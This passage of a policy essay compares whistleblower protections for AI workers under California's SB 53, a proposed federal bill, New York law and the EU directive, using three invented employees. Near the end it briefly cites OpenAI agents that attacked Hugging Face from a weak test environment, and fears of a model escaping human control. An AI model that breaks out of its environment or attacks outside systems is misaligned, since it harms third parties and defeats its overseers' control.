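The protection for reporting violations may matter more in disputes over testing. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, so it breaks the law if it skips a test the framework requires. An employee who objects to a rushed test like GPT-4o's can now cite the published framework, which did not have this legal force in 2024.

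How much this helps depends on the wording of the framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still faces in carrying out the law. An employee would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to run "appropriate" evaluations. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

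She must also report to the right recipient. The law lists the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must report critical incidents there and members of the public may too. An employee who warned the office about a danger that broke no law might have no protection. A company lawyer may not qualify as a recipient either, unless the lawyer has authority over her or also works on these risks.

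### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, but not with any officer or director the employee accuses.

An employee who reports anonymously will find it harder to prove retaliation. If the company later fires her, she has to show that it knew or guessed who wrote the report. In a team of three testers, the company may easily guess, but it can also easily deny having done so.

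The causation test is the same as under section 1102.6. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could be worth more to a safety researcher than money received several years later.

An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The new sections do not mention lost pay or other damages, but they leave other remedies available, so most plaintiffs would probably add a claim under section 1102.5. They may also need that claim to get the 90-day presumption, because SB 53's protections are in a separate chapter of the Labor Code. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply to breaches such as failing to publish or follow a framework, not to retaliation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

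SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, a response to the sort of exit agreement OpenAI once used.

Late changes to SB 53 removed protections for contractors and reduced the maximum civil penalty, which had been $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the narrower eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong, because employees outside the safety teams can still use section 1102.5 to report violations of SB 53. An accountant is protected if she reports that her company broke its framework, but neither law protects her if she reports only that the model is dangerous.

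The public does not yet know how often employees have used SB 53. Their reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the attorney general's first annual summary is due from January 1, 2027.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report certain matters.

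An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, such as an unprotected server holding a new model. The term has little to do with whether a product is safe, so it would not cover a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas.

Most safety complaints would instead have to qualify as an "AI violation", which means either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and no threshold of computing power. Its definition of AI includes an "embodied robot" but excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. A company might argue that a household robot is such a product.

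A whistleblower could report to a supervisor, a colleague she reasonably believes can address the problem, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. If her employer punished her, she would first complain to the Labor Department under the procedure in AIR21, the aviation law. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She could win reinstatement, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

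The bill allows up to six years to sue, but an employee can sue only after complaining to the department, and the bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint. AIR21's 90-day limit would probably apply, so an employee who relied on the six years could miss it and lose her claim.

No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. SB 53 doesn't ban forced arbitration, and federal arbitration law would probably override a state ban. The federal ban would help robot engineers in particular, since the federal laws on consumer products and motor vehicles don't prevent arbitration.

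In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill's May 2025 referral to a committee as the latest action. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, as Sayidali and colleagues report. Congress passes a defense bill almost every year, so the amendment had a better chance of passing than a separate bill. As of December 5, Congress does not appear to have enacted either version.

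### Would Congress override the states?

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protections and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a three-year restriction on state AI laws. Trahan's office said whistleblower and other standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", ArcaMax reported.

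The two representatives replaced the draft with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the new bill for containing "not one word" of the whistleblower protections. The omission is odd because Obernolte had also introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

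The July bill would have overridden state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Even if SB 53's whistleblower sections had survived, they could have lost much of their value, because employees couldn't report a company for violating its state-law duty to follow a framework if Congress had abolished that duty.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft that would override state AI laws. Two days after that report, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to preserve states' power to go further than federal law. The coalition said whistleblower protection deserved attention but did not include it in its minimum demands.

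The main bills have since changed direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Schiff announced his bill on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors call "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

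It is less clear whether the three bills protect whistleblowers. The SAFE AI sponsors did not mention such protections in their November announcement, and Hashim and colleagues don't discuss them, though the bills may still include them. Even without them, the SAFE AI Act could help employees in California, because it would require models to meet government safety standards and section 1102.5 protects people who report violations of federal law.

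### New York

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53 and a new Illinois law, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees who report suspected violations of any law, which will include the RAISE Act. It also protects employees who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if that conduct is legal. Individuals working as independent contractors have the same protection. New York therefore needs a special law for AI whistleblowers much less than California does.

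### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires each member country to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. It has explicitly covered the AI Act since August 2, 2026, according to Koivula and Koch. Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers can qualify for protection.

The AI Act also gives a chatbot tester firmer rules to cite than Kim had. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

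The directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have occurred or "are very likely to occur". In California, xAI could argue that the law protects only reports of past or present violations, but that argument would be weaker under the directive. A whistleblower may report to the company or directly to the authorities. She may also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

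Once a whistleblower shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes retaliation. The employer must then prove that it had good reasons for its action. The directive sets no 90-day limit on this presumption. Compensation varies by country, because each country writes its own law to carry out the directive.

The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, runs its own reporting channel. People with a professional connection to the provider of such a model can use it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

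An engineer in San Francisco can report to the EU's AI Office, but EU law probably won't protect her from being fired for it. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, advises that the protection against retaliation covers people whose contracts fall under EU law. Others must rely on the AI Office to keep their identities secret. For them, reporting to the California attorney general may be safer.

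### Three invented employees

A safety engineer at a company that makes humanoid robots for factories reports that the robots can fracture a skull and that they work within reach of staff. A chatbot tester on the safety team of a large frontier developer reports that the company released a model without running the biological-weapons test it had promised in its framework. A self-employed contractor paid by the same developer to look for weaknesses in the model also reports the missing test.

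| Law | Robot safety engineer | Chatbot tester | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No | Yes | No |
| Section 740, New York | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not enacted | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| EU directive, for work under an EU contract | Yes, for breaches of product-safety law | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act |

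SB 53 doesn't protect the robot engineer because her employer probably doesn't train a large enough model. Training a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² calculations, less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. Using another company's frontier model in the robot would not make her employer a frontier developer. Even if the company trained a model that large, one robot arm is unlikely to injure more than 50 people in a single incident. She would have to rely on section 1102.5 and the workplace-safety laws, as Figure's former safety chief does.

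Under the federal bill, her employer could object that workers in a closed factory are not the public. She could answer that the danger also extends to customers' employees and visitors, or that the company was violating federal workplace law. The EU directive has a similar gap because it lists product safety but not workplace safety. In some countries, it might not cover a complaint about how the company uses its own robots.

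The chatbot tester's best claim under SB 53 is that the company skipped a test, because that claim doesn't require her to predict 50 deaths. Under the federal bill, she would have to show that releasing the model untested was a substantial and specific danger, because breaking a California law is not a federal violation. AIWI lists the lack of protection for reports about state AI law as one of the bill's gaps.

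The contractor's protection under the federal bill depends on who pays her, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. If she worked for a testing firm, the bill would stop the firm from punishing her, but the developer could ask the firm to take her off the project or not renew the firm's contract. AIWI wants clearer protection for these evaluators too. The EU directive protects them better because it covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

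California removed contractors from its whistleblower protections shortly before the federal government began asking companies to use more contractors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

### How wide should the protection be?

Supporters of wider protection argue mainly that AI can be dangerous without breaking a law. Sayidali and colleagues use the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as an example. If an employee had seen beforehand that the test environment was weak and warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her, because a weak test environment may not break any law. The Institute for Law & AI considers protection for reports of danger the federal bill's most important feature. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible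 Innovation, told the Office of Senator Coons (2025) that employees have firsthand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public.

The case for reporting dangers is strong, although its supporters sometimes understate what SB 53 does. The law also protects reports of violations, which Sayidali and colleagues overlook when they write that it protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

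Sayidali and colleagues also want Congress to go further than its own bill. Under the bill, an employee could defeat a secrecy agreement after speaking up, but a company could still ask her to sign one. Many employees don't know that such agreements are unenforceable, so they stay quiet. Sayidali and colleagues suggest a ban like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which one company paid an $18 million penalty. They would also protect unpaid outside researchers, who can lose access to a model after finding something embarrassing, and have the law state expressly that taking back an employee's shares is retaliation.

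Objections to these laws appear less in public campaigns than in lawmakers' choices and employers' arguments in court. The first is that reports could reveal secrets. The California Legislature exempted employees' reports from public-records requests and told the attorney general to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing them to other agencies. It also found that the reports could threaten public safety if disclosed. This concern is serious because a good report on biological risk might have to include the dangerous answer. But it is a better argument against protecting leaks to newspapers than against protecting confidential reports to officials, and most of these measures protect only reports to officials or inside the company.

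Vagueness is a harder problem. Google told a California court that its dispute with a fired researcher was only a disagreement between scientists, and a company could say the same about most arguments over whether a model is dangerous. Because safety testers are hired to find dangers, an employer may worry that it can never dismiss a bad tester if each finding counts as a protected report. But an employer with good records can still win, as it can under the *Lawson* test.

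Courts have some experience with the phrase "substantial and specific danger", long used in the whistleblower law for federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered the case of a police chief who had warned that understaffing made parks and a parkway less safe. The court said judges should consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. A danger that would cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.

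That test would suit the robot engineer, whose colleagues stand next to the machine. A researcher who fears that a model two generations away will escape human control could find it much harder to meet. The harm she predicts is enormous, but a judge may decide it is not likely or soon enough. Even the federal bill, then, might not protect the warnings that first worried many of its supporters.

The remaining objection is that special laws overlap with general ones. An employee in California now has to work out whether her employer is a frontier developer, whether she is a covered employee, and whether the danger is catastrophic, even though section 1102.5 may already protect her. Trahan's office wanted a single federal standard. California could also follow New York and extend section 1102.5 to cover reports of dangers to public health and safety. That would protect robot engineers as well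 as chatbot testers, regardless of how much computation was used to train a model.
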